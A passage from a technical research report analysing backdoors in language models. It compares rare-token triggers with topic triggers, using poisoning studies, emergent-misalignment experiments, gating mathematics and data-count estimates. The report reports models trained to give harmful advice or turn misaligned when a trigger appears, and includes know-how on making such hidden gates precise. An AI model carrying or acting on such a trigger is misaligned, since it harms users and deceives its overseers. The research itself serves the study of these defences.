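$$F(h) = \alpha\,(n\cdot h) + \beta\,(u\cdot h).$$

Either signal can raise $F$, and removing the component disables both. But learning $\beta$ doesn't change the output on any input where $u\cdot h = 0$, so the shared component by itself causes no interference. Interference would come from changes to $\alpha$ or to later weights that ordinary French also uses. It should be clearest on clean inputs that should be answered in French, and a test on English prompts alone could miss it. The Gaperon studies can't measure this, since they don't compare the models with otherwise identical ones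 trained without the phrases.

The argument about separability applies to detecting the trigger and carrying its signal through the layers. A rare token has no obvious advantage over a topic when the model carries out the behaviour, because either trigger would have to produce the same French output.

The layer numbers only partly support this account. The probes miss the signal most clearly up to layer 26, and the head with the greatest overlap is in layer 27. But when Kulumba and colleagues patched each layer's attention as a whole, they found no clear contribution from layers 27 to 30. The evidence also comes from different phrases, since they traced only the French one, while removing the shared heads had a clear effect only for German in the larger models.

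Antoun and colleagues found that removing features at layer 15 cut the rate of switching to German from 92% to zero, but adding trigger features hardly ever induced the switch. They suggest that this is because less than 1% of the training text was German. However, a feature from an autoencoder trained without the trigger phrases made 93% of clean prompts continue in German. A single direction can therefore induce German, and it seems to be different from the directions that detect the phrase.

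### Untested triggers and behaviours

Gaperon learned its phrases during its original training, and fine-tuning may produce a different arrangement. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the same vector to every prompt, at the last token before the answer, yet the model still chose according to the trigger, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

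Their tentative explanation is that the trigger's own vectors already point partly towards risk, and the added vector makes the model attend to them. If so, the model needs no new detector. But the added vector also acts on clean inputs, so clean behaviour is preserved only if the vector has little effect without the trigger.

Harmful behaviour may also have fewer shared circuits than language does. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that the direction separating misaligned from aligned answers differed with the subject of the training data, whereas earlier work had reported a cosine of around 0.8 between such directions.

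The largest gap in the evidence is that a limited search found no study that traces a topic trigger with these methods, in Gaperon or any other model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), one model works whales into its answers when the prompt contains a fixed string, so the topic is in the output rather than the trigger. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traces attention heads in three models trained on harmful examples, but it concerns misbehaviour that spreads to unrelated contexts. Dubiński and colleagues study models that misbehave on prompts resembling their harmful training examples. They cite the overlap of heads in Gaperon as a possible reason why conditional behaviours are hard to remove, but that overlap comes from fixed phrases, and a topic might use different heads.

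A direct comparison would train one copy of a model to switch to French after a Latin phrase, and another to switch whenever a question is about fish. Both copies would have to produce the same behaviour, so a difference in interference would point to how the model detects the trigger or carries its signal to later layers. For the fish trigger, patching would need pairs of closely matched questions instead of fake Latin phrases. One pair could ask how to grill mackerel and how to grill chicken.

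## Why does a gate on a topic overlap with ordinary data?

A question about grilling mackerel and one about grilling chicken have nearly everything in common except the fish. A gate on the topic of fish has to detect that one difference in a hidden vector that also represents the cooking, the grill and the request for advice. The part of the vector that represents fish also represents related things, such as boats and the sea. "Which ports does the ferry call at?" is a question about travel, but it involves boats and the sea, as many questions about cod do.

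### How a model represents a topic

Few documents have only one topic. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard statistical method, therefore describes a document as a mixture, for instance 60% cooking, 30% fish and 10% travel, and describes each topic by how probable it makes each word. A model that predicts the next word has good reason to estimate this mixture. Write $\theta$ for the mixture and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the words so far. If we ignore word order,

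$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int p(x_{n+1}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,d\theta.$$

The best prediction averages over all possible mixtures, giving more weight to those that fit the text so far.

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models encode a document's topic mixture. They fitted LDA with 20 topics to two collections of text, then trained linear probes to predict each document's mixture from a language model's vectors. With the best model, the probe agreed with LDA on the main topic of 88.5% of Wikipedia texts and 62.9% of newsgroup posts, compared with 5% for guessing. Probes on earlier and later layers did about equally well. Probes on a GPT-2 with random weights still reached 58.1% and 27.3%, presumably because even random embeddings distinguish words. Much of the topic signal is therefore in single words like "cod", and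 training adds the rest.

Related topics also tend to share directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, and then to reconstruct the list. The compressed vector had fewer dimensions than there were words, so the words' vectors had to overlap. Let $f_j$ be 1 if word $j$ occurs and 0 otherwise, and let $w_j$ be its vector. The network's estimate for word $i$ is

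$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|w_i|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j + b_i\Big),$$

where $b_i$ is an offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The sum is the contribution of all the other words in the passage.

Prieto and colleagues found that a network gave overlapping vectors to words that often occur together, so "December" raised the estimate for "Christmas". Earlier work had mostly treated such contributions from other words as noise, but in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", they improved the estimate for that word. The overlap was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

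A network trained on word lists is much simpler than a language model, but the same reasoning suggests that a language model would give fish and ports overlapping vectors, because the two subjects often appear in the same passages. This overlap helps the model predict text, since a mention of a harbour makes fish more likely, but it also causes false positives for a gate on fish. A nonsense string doesn't regularly appear with any particular subject in ordinary text, so this mechanism gives it no such overlap.

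### One feature and three subjects

Suppose a model's fish feature averages 5 on questions about fish, 3 on questions about ports and 1 on unrelated text. A gate that multiplies the feature by 0.2 gives average scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate opens on questions about ports as well as fish. Unrelated text stays below the threshold but still scores 0.2, where a gate on an unused direction would give it zero.

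A different line would solve the problem. A slope of 0.5 and an offset of $-1.5$ give scores of 1, 0 and $-1$. But training will find this line only if the data favour it. Suppose the training set contains only fish questions with a target of 1 and unrelated text with a target of 0. The line that fits both has a slope of 0.25 and an offset of $-0.25$, which puts ports at 0.5, on the threshold. No example in this training set moves that score up or down.

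If training strengthens the gate without enough clean examples to limit it, all three scores rise together. Raising the slope from 0.2 to 0.5 with no offset gives even unrelated text a score of 0.5. This could partly explain why, in the fish-recipe models of Dubiński and colleagues, larger shares of poisonous recipes also led to misaligned answers to prompts unrelated to the sea, especially in GPT-4.1. The harmful training could also have made the models worse in general, without involving a fish feature.

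### What spread does to the error rates

The averages leave out how much individual questions vary. A question about filleting trout probably activates the fish feature more than one about the price of a fishing licence. Suppose that the feature's values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, both for triggered inputs and for clean ones, and that the two means are a distance $d$ apart. To get a hit rate of 95%, the threshold has to be 1.645 below the mean of the triggered inputs, which is $d - 1.645$ above the mean of the clean ones. The false positive rate is then

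$$1 - \Phi(d - 1.645),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

The harm from a given false positive rate depends on how common the topic is. In the last two columns of this table, one input in 1,000 is on topic, so a million inputs contain 1,000 on-topic ones, and the gate opens correctly on 950 of them.

| Distance $d$ | False positive rate | Wrong firings per million inputs | Share of firings that are correct |
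|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | about 361,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.9% | about 9,300 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | about 7 | 99% |

At $d = 4$, more than nine in ten of the gate's firings are wrong, even though its hit rate is 95% and its false positive rate is below 1%. At $d = 6$, nearly all of its firings are correct. The last row is probably optimistic for a real model, because it depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where real values are unlikely to follow a normal curve closely.

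Of the three subjects, ports are at a distance of 2 from fish and unrelated text is at a distance of 4, so the same gate opens on 36% of port questions and 0.9% of unrelated text. If port questions make up 1% of clean inputs, they cause about 28% of the false positives.

We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate $d$ from a measured hit rate $H$ and false positive rate $F$:

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(1-F).$$

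The fruit model's rates of 91% and 1% correspond to a distance of about 3.7. If one request in 1,000 were about fruit, only about 8% of the model's refusals would be correct. This figure is rough because the 1% false positive rate comes from a single refusal.

### Overlap in the world and overlap in the representation

Some of a topic gate's errors come from the topic itself, which has no sharp edge. People may disagree about borderline cases such as dolphins. Let $\eta(x)$ be the share of people who would say that input $x$ is on topic. Even the best possible gate disagrees with a randomly chosen person at an average rate of

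$$E\big[\min(\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x))\big],$$

where $E$ is the average over all inputs. If people split evenly on one question in 500 and agree on all the others, this is one error in 1,000 questions. That is as many errors as there are on-topic questions in the table above, and no amount of data or training can remove them.

The ferry question is different. Nobody would say it is about fish, so the overlap is in the model's representation, and a better readout can reduce it. For instance, the gate could combine several features. If the features vary independently and feature $i$ separates the two groups by a distance of $d_i$, the best weighted sum separates them by

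$$d = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots}$$

Four features with a distance of 2 each give a combined distance of $d = 4$, which lowers the false positive rate from 36% to 0.9%. Features that tend to rise and fall together usually help less.

A threshold can help too. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, words that often appear near "Beatles" raised the network's estimate for "Beatles" in passages that didn't contain it. A negative offset, together with the ReLU, suppressed these false positives. Their results also show that overlap doesn't always require a threshold. No month's vector was orthogonal to all the others, yet a purely linear readout of which months occurred explained 98% of the variance.

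A better readout can't separate two topics that the model represents as one. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that correlated features sometimes merge into a single feature. If fish and ports had merged into one feature at some layer, no gate reading only that feature could separate them. Fine-tuning would have to change the earlier layers to represent the two separately.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large each kind of overlap can be. They generated 100-word documents from five artificial topics, so they knew each document's true topic mixture. They compared LDA, which assumes exactly the process that generated the documents, with a probe on a small transformer trained on the same documents.

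| Mixtures | Main topic correct, LDA | Main topic correct, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Less even | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| More even | 79.6% | 70.5% |

If LDA is close to the best possible method here, as Zhang and colleagues assume, its errors come from the documents themselves. For the more even mixtures, the documents would then account for about 20 of the probe's 30 points of error, and the transformer or the probe for the other nine or so. This split won't carry over directly to a gate on fish, because longer documents would show their mixtures more clearly and because noticing a dominant topic is easier than deciding which of two nearly equal topics is larger.

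Most topic gates probably have both kinds of overlap. More training data can teach the fish model to ignore ferries, but it can't determine whether the model should respond to dolphins.

### Topic features already exist

A gate on a topic might be quicker to learn than one on a rare string, even if it is imprecise. The model has already learned to represent common topics because predicting text requires it, but it may have no detector for a new combination of tokens. This could be why the unseen DNA motif took longer to learn.

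Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built such gates without changing the model's weights. They collected hidden vectors from 4,050 harmful requests and as many ordinary ones, then found the main direction separating the two groups. For each new prompt, they measured how closely its hidden vector aligned with that direction. If the result fell on the harmful side of a threshold, they added another vector that makes the model refuse. In one model, they could run this check as early as layer 7 of 32.

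The table gives refusal rates for three models before and after Lee and colleagues added the gate.

| Model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after | Harmless prompts, before | Harmless prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The gate greatly increased refusals of harmful prompts and added at most 2.2 percentage points to refusals of harmless ones. Using more examples to find the direction soon stopped helping. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the method relies on representations the model already has, so their quality matters more than the amount of data.

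This is good evidence that a gate on a meaning can work without extensive training, although "harmful" is a type of request rather than a topic. It is weaker evidence that such a gate is precise, because the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the general collection of instructions, and few of those resemble a harmful request. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), linear probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't carry over to another. The models and methods differ between the two papers, so the type of prompt may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect a large gap if near misses lie much closer to the trigger than ordinary prompts do.

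Lee and colleagues also made models refuse every prompt outside a single category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and generally worked better the further a category's prompts were from those of the other categories, as measured by a separate text-embedding model. They tried this with only five categories, so the relationship is suggestive at best.

A topic gate may need fewer triggered examples than a gate on a new string, because the network already has a feature for the topic and only has to connect it to the behaviour. But it can still need more clean examples, because the network learns from those where the topic ends.

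### When clean data seldom mention the topic

Some topics are rare in ordinary data. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied gates on rare natural inputs. As in Yoo and Kwak's work, the setting was federated learning, and a few dishonest participants trained their copies of the model to give wrong answers on these inputs. In one task, they trained it to classify positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. In another, they trained it to complete sentences about Athens with unflattering words. The other three tasks used images. In one of these, they trained the model to label photographs of one airline's planes as trucks.

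Although these triggers are defined by meaning and have no fixed wording or pixel pattern, the models learned them in all five tasks. In one image task, the trigger was the digit 7 as nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish priests wrote it in church records. For this task, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues also checked whether the trigger inputs were rare in the network's representations. They estimated the density of ordinary digits in the vectors of the network's second-to-last layer, and the digits from the church records lay in a region of much lower density.

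Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues then gave some of the rare examples, with correct labels, to honest participants. As the honest participants' share rose from 0% to 50% to 90%, the gate weakened in all five tasks, though it was still fairly strong at 50%. They believe that honest training on these examples erases the gate. *RoFL* (2021), which compares rare targets with typical ones, argues that gates on rare inputs persist because honest participants seldom have such inputs and so seldom correct the model's behaviour on them. Yoo and Kwak gave a similar explanation for rare tokens.

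Nearby clean data are a problem even when the labels don't conflict. Giving a natural input a different output from a clean input close to it takes a large change in the weights, just as a short trigger needs large weights. *Attack of the Tails* proves a bound of this type for one layer of a deep network and uses it to argue for choosing rare inputs.

How well clean data cover the region where triggered inputs lie may therefore matter more than whether the trigger is a token or a meaning. The error bounds that Wang and colleagues derived for fixed triggers are consistent with this, since they depend on the density of clean data around the triggered inputs and not on what the trigger means. *RoFL* describes an artificial trigger as a way of moving an input into a new, rare group. On this view, adding "abc123" to a cake recipe moves it into a rare group, just as a Swedish priest's handwriting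 does with the digit 7.

If this is right, a token trigger that resembles common tokens should have some of the same problems as a topic. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to give wrong labels when a text contained "James Bond". The full name produced the wrong label in 87% of tests, and "James" alone did so in 43%, compared with an error rate of about 20% without a trigger. They then trained models on several names at once. When the extra names had embeddings close to those of "James Bond", such as "Jim Bar", the rate for "James" alone rose to 71%. With more distant names it stayed at 43%, so the increase depended on how similar the names were, not just on how many there were. Training on similar names seems to have produced a gate on a whole region of names, which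 is something between a single name and a topic.

A rare topic differs from a rare token in that its features can be common even when their combination is rare. For example, a tweet about the director Yorgos Lanthimos shares most of its features with tweets about other directors, so a gate on this topic could also fire on many tweets about Greek cinema.

Coverage also has to be measured on both the clean training data, which can correct the gate, and the clean inputs that users send after training, which determine how often it misfires. A rare token is absent from both, but a topic can be missing from the first and common in the second. For example, users may often ask about ports even if the fine-tuning set contains no questions about them.

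## How much extra data does a semantic gate need?

A model can learn to misbehave on fish from triggered examples, but it needs contrast data to learn to misbehave only on fish. By this argument, a topic gate should need more contrast data than a token gate. We can roughly estimate the difference using the perceptron, one of the oldest methods for training a linear classifier.

### From the gap to the number of mistakes

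The perceptron starts with its weight vector $w$ at zero and goes through the examples one at a time. Each example has a hidden vector $h$ and a label $y$, which is $+1$ for a triggered input and $-1$ for a clean one. The perceptron predicts the label from the sign of $w\cdot h$. If the prediction is wrong or the score is exactly zero, it adds $y\,h$ to $w$. Otherwise it leaves $w$ unchanged.

Suppose that no hidden vector is longer than $R$ and that a perfect gate exists. This means that some direction $u$ of length 1 satisfies $y\,(u\cdot h)\ge\gamma$ for every example, with $\gamma$ above zero. The number $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance from the gate's boundary to the nearest example. After $M$ mistakes,

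$$u\cdot w \ge M\gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad |w|^2 \le M R^2.$$

The inequality on the left holds because each correction adds at least $\gamma$ to $u\cdot w$. The one on the right holds because each correction adds $|h|^2 + 2y\,(w\cdot h)$ to $|w|^2$, and $y\,(w\cdot h)$ is never positive when the prediction was wrong. Since $u\cdot w$ can't be larger than $|w|$, it follows that $M\gamma\le\sqrt{M}\,R$, and therefore

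$$M \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

If the boundary lies midway between the triggered inputs and the nearest clean ones, the margin is half the gap between them. If a nonsense string moves some feature to 5 and clean inputs stay at 0, the gap is 5 and the margin is 2.5. If the trigger is the topic of fish and also moves the feature to 5, clean inputs such as port questions already reach 3, so the gap is 2 and the margin is 1. With the same $R$, the bound on mistakes is $(2.5/1)^2 = 6.25$ times as high for the topic. If $R$ is 10, the bound is 16 mistakes for the string and 100 for the topic. To guarantee a mistake rate of at most 1% over a single pass through the data, the string would need 1,600 examples and the topic 10,000.

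### Why the bound is not a forecast

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual number of mistakes can be far lower. Suppose there is one triggered input at $(10, 1)$ and one clean input at $(10, -1)$, where the first number represents shared content and the second represents the trigger. The bound is 101 mistakes, but the perceptron makes only two. The first correction sets the weights to $(10, 1)$, and the second changes them to $(0, 2)$, which classifies both inputs correctly.

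Fine-tuning also differs from the perceptron in ways that could raise or lower this number. It starts from a trained network and can change the hidden vectors, which might widen the gap. The factor of 6.25 is best read as a sign that the amount of data needed may rise steeply as the gap narrows.

The margin also depends on which clean inputs are in the training set. Without any port questions, the nearest clean inputs in the fish example are at 1, so the gap is 4 and the bound is 25, not far above the string's 16. A model could therefore learn a broad gate that opens on both ports and fish with almost as little data as a token gate. The extra data is needed to narrow the gate to fish.

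### Why near misses count for more

In the two-input example, the clean input differed from the triggered one only in the trigger, so a single correction cancelled all the shared content. A clean example about tax law would have left most of that content in the weights.

Near misses also change the gate more than unrelated examples do. For a gate $g = \sigma(z)$ trained with the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a clean example pushes the score $z$ down in proportion to $g$. An unrelated question with a score of $-4$ has $g = 0.018$, while a port question on the boundary has $g = 0.5$, so the port question pushes its score down about 28 times as hard. Once the gate gives tax questions low scores, training on more of them changes it very little.

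Random sampling rarely finds near misses. If 1% of clean inputs are about ports, finding 100 port questions means sampling about 10,000 inputs.

Without contrast data, we expect misbehaviour to fade gradually with distance from the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice or insecure code, then scored how evil the models' answers to 822 real user prompts were. For each prompt, they measured how far its hidden vector in the original model lay from the average vector of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, distance and evilness had an average rank correlation of $-0.73$. The original models' answers showed almost no such pattern.

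That figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. The advice datasets had a second problem, because open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data and also leave more room for an evil answer. The pattern also appeared in the insecure-code data, which this second problem hardly affected.

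### How many examples does a fixed string need?

The best baseline for a token trigger comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested whether each had learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents containing the phrase were enough to teach this behaviour, but 100 were not.

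The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about equally strong. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the size of the dataset cancels out and only the number of triggered examples matters. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the hit rate.

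The number 250 counts triggered examples. In the runs from scratch, the contrast data were simply the rest of the training text, and nobody had to select them. Many of the altered documents also began with a stretch of ordinary text before the phrase, so they contained some contrast of their own. (The fine-tuning runs did include matched requests without the trigger.)

Souly and colleagues didn't test topic triggers, so their experiment doesn't show how many examples one needs. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples. Producing gibberish is a drastic change that takes no skill, so we shouldn't treat 250 as a constant for all token triggers.

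### Harmful examples with nothing to contrast them

If a fixed string needs no specially chosen contrast data, does it need any contrast data at all? Saxena's models, which learned to give harmful advice when a prompt ended with a fixed request, come close to testing this. Some of them were trained only on harmful examples. The table shows how often they gave misaligned answers to general questions without and with the request.

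| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Sport advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.0% / 22.8% | 16.25% / 40.0% | 2.5% / 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.2% / 13.0% | 13.75% / 21.25% | 1.25% / 8.75% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1.0% / 12.2% | 6.25% / 32.5% | 2.5% / 26.25% |

After training on medical advice, the model misbehaved almost only when the request was present. Adding benign medical examples made little difference, with misbehaviour rates of 0.2% to 0.5% without the request and 11.8% to 21.8% with it. Saxena concludes that a semantic trigger confines misbehaviour even without any contrast between good and bad training data. But the rates without the request were already close to zero, so benign examples could hardly lower them, and financial advice would have been a better test.

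The request is an appended instruction, so it is closer to a fixed string than to a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained a harmful persona into a model under one system prompt, and the persona also appeared under prompts with the opposite meaning. This is another reason not to treat the request as a semantic trigger, since a gate on an instruction doesn't necessarily follow what the instruction means.

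The harmful answers in Saxena's training set contained another cue, because they were wrapped in the start and end tags that the request asked for. A model could have learned to give harmful advice after writing an opening tag, which it would rarely write without the request. If so, the gate depended partly on the answer's format.

### Can old habits replace contrast data?

The linear theory predicts some leakage when every training example has the trigger, because training also strengthens the effect of whatever else the examples share. That leakage could be hard to see if the model rarely gave misaligned answers before training. Suppose the score for a misaligned answer starts at $-6$, a probability of 0.25%, and training raises it by 5 on triggered inputs. The probability on those inputs becomes $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. If half of the increase carries over to clean inputs, their score rises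 to $-3.5$, a probability of only 3%. If a fifth carries over, their score rises to $-5$, a probability of 0.7%.

A good starting habit can therefore hide a leaky gate, but it can't fully replace contrast data. Clean examples push the score back down whenever the gate starts to open, whereas the habit provides only an initial margin that longer or stronger harmful training should eventually overcome.

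Saxena's figures suggest that habit alone doesn't explain the leakage. With the request, Qwen after medical training and Llama after financial training gave misaligned answers at similar rates, 22.8% and 21.25%. Without it, the rates were 0.0% and 13.75%. If the same share of the increase had carried over to prompts without the request in both models, we would expect more similar leakage, unless the models started with very different habits.

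Saxena attributes the weaker containment for finance to overlap with general knowledge, since ideas like risk and investment come up in many contexts. A simpler explanation is that the standard set of eight test questions includes "How do I make a quick buck?", which invites financial advice. If a model gave harmful answers to that question alone, its misalignment rate could reach 12.5%, nearly all of Llama's 13.75%. The leak would then be weak evidence of how well the model separates inputs with the request from those without it.

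The samples are also small. Every figure for finance and sport is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per condition rather than the 400 that the described method implies. With 80 answers, 2.5% would be two answers. The gap between finance and sport is still large for Qwen and Llama, but for Gemma it would be five answers against two.

### Keeping bad medical advice medical

A more direct test of a topic gate is to train a model to give bad medical advice but answer everything else normally. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn this, but general misalignment is the easier solution.

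A model trained only on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then mixed in good advice on other subjects. With five good examples for every bad one, the misalignment still spread to general questions. It took twelve good examples per bad one to bring the general rate to zero, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. No mixture produced a gate that reliably triggered bad medical advice while keeping general answers aligned.

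What worked was a penalty on changing the model's behaviour outside medicine. The total loss was

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{other}},$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the error on the bad medical advice, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on other subjects. For a single prediction, with $p_0$ for the original probabilities and $p$ for the new ones, the divergence is

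$$D = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\ln\frac{p_0(t)}{p(t)}.$$

Researchers call this kind of penalty KL regularisation. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and gave no misaligned answers to the general ones.

To make the data for the penalty, a language model rewrote medical examples as questions in another field, such as finance, while keeping their structure as similar as possible. Each question came with a correct and an incorrect answer, and the penalty used both. This may be why the penalty worked when training on good advice did not. Training on a good answer about finance only makes that answer more likely. The penalty also covered the bad answers, so the trained model had to keep treating them as the original model did.

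The strength of the penalty mattered too. Suppose the original model gives a harmful continuation a probability of 1%. If fine-tuning raises this to 30%, the divergence is about 0.31. If fine-tuning raises it only to 2%, the divergence is 0.003, a hundred times smaller. A weak penalty therefore does little to prevent a small increase. With smaller values of $\lambda$, some models looked narrow, but the general misalignment reappeared when the researchers scaled up the trained weights.

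Where the penalty applies matters just as much. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, also used a KL penalty, but applied it to the harmful training examples. This stopped the misalignment from spreading but also kept the model from learning the narrow misbehaviour. A penalty therefore helps shape the gate when it applies to nearby clean inputs, but on triggered inputs it interferes with learning the behaviour being gated.

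### Why training drifts back to the general solution

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three set-ups, which ranged from a single added vector to a larger set of added weights. To measure efficiency, they scaled the trained weights up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss and usually needed smaller weights to do so. To measure stability, they replaced the trained weights $x$ with

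$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon\,y,$$

where $y$ is random noise orthogonal to $x$. As $\varepsilon$ grew, the narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three set-ups. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned again.

We would expect these larger weights from a gate that has to separate close neighbours. But we can't tell from the comparison how much of the increase comes from detecting medicine and how much from the behaviour. The original model may already represent "misaligned in everything" well. Soligo and colleagues report that the general direction had more influence on predictions of pre-training text, which supports this possibility.

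Li and colleagues found that this general direction is less general than it seems. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77 in one model, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of $-0.04$. Misalignment that seems to affect every kind of prompt could partly be misalignment on prompts that resemble requests for advice, and that resemblance would itself be a broad gate.

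### Does a faulty gate cost too much?

The researchers suggested another explanation. A gated model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question and is penalised heavily for it. A model that always misbehaves avoids this error, so training would favour having no gate.

We can estimate how much loss an imperfect gate adds by using the mixture from the start of this report. If the original model assigns almost no probability to a bad answer, a gate that is open to degree $g$ adds $-\ln g$ to the loss on that answer. A gate that is 95% open on every medical question therefore adds only 0.05. Complete misses add more. Suppose the gate stays shut on 1% of medical questions, and the original model assigns the bad answer a probability $e^{20}$ times lower than the misaligned model does. Each miss then adds 20, which is 0.2 when averaged over all medical questions, or four times the loss added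 by the gate that is always 95% open.

The suggestion is right about the direction, because when every training example contains the trigger, closing the gate can only raise the loss. This could also explain why containment was so easy in Saxena's medical models. A fixed request is easy to detect, so a gate on it barely raises the loss, and training does little to remove it.

A gate can avoid missing medical questions by opening too readily, but this can explain misfires on closely related questions much better than misfires on distant ones. If medical and unrelated questions are six standard deviations apart, a threshold low enough to catch 99.99% of medical questions lets in only about 1% of unrelated ones. A gate with that threshold would misfire on dentistry or nutrition, but it wouldn't make the model misaligned about dinner guests or world government.

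The general solution's lower training loss is consistent with the suggestion, but the extra penalty used to train the narrow models could also explain it, since we would expect that penalty to worsen their fit to the medical data. A better test would check whether the narrow model's loss is concentrated on questions that are only marginally medical. One participant in the discussion proposed a similar test.

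### One chat example for every nine of code

Dubiński and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Even when only 10% of the examples were chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2.1%.

The model was still misaligned when given a coding-style prompt, which told it to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string, whatever the question was about.

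| Share of insecure code | Chat examples per code example | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The ratio of chat to code is 36 times as high in the top row as in the bottom one, yet the rate for GPT-4o is only about a tenth lower. Very few chat examples were enough to teach the model to behave in chat. None of them showed a question in a code template with a good answer, so they did little to narrow the gate on the code side. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 chat examples, instead of mixing the two, gave the same pattern, with no misaligned answers to the standard questions and some under the coding prompt.

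For medical advice, five good examples per bad one were too few to stop the spread. For code, one chat example per nine was nearly enough, a ratio about 45 times lower. The size of the margin may explain the difference. Code and chat differ in format, vocabulary and purpose, so the margin between them is wide. Bad medical advice and good financial advice are both short answers to someone asking what to do, so the margin between them is narrower.

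Li and colleagues provide some support for this. They rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the versions in code form produced about half as much misalignment on the standard questions.

The factor of 45 is still a loose comparison, because the models were different and insecure code tends to cause less misalignment than bad advice. The chat data also resembled the standard test questions, so they may have protected the prompts that the test used. Even contrast data of the same form can leave a gate too wide. Dubiński and colleagues' recipe models had ordinary recipes without fish as contrast data, and their gate still opened on sea-related questions.

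### Choosing examples instead of adding more

Kaczér and colleagues varied both the amount and the selection of benign data. Their training sets combined harmful examples about code, law, medicine or security with general instructions and good answers, which added between 1% and 50% more data. They either chose the good examples at random or ranked them by

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon},$$

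where $L_{\text{al}}$ is an aligned model's loss on the answer, $L_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of several misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. An example ranks high if the aligned model finds its answer likely and the misaligned ones don't.

Random examples had only a modest effect on the spread of misalignment, and large amounts of them made the answers less coherent. The selected examples worked better on both counts and still let the model learn the narrow misbehaviour. (Kaczér and colleagues first removed refusals, which otherwise dominated the top of the ranking.)

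This supports the idea that a few informative examples help more than many random ones. But the ranking favours answers that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, whatever the subject, whereas a near miss is informative because it resembles a triggered input. Ranking good examples by their closeness to the harmful topic would test the margin argument more directly.

### A comparison in which topics did better

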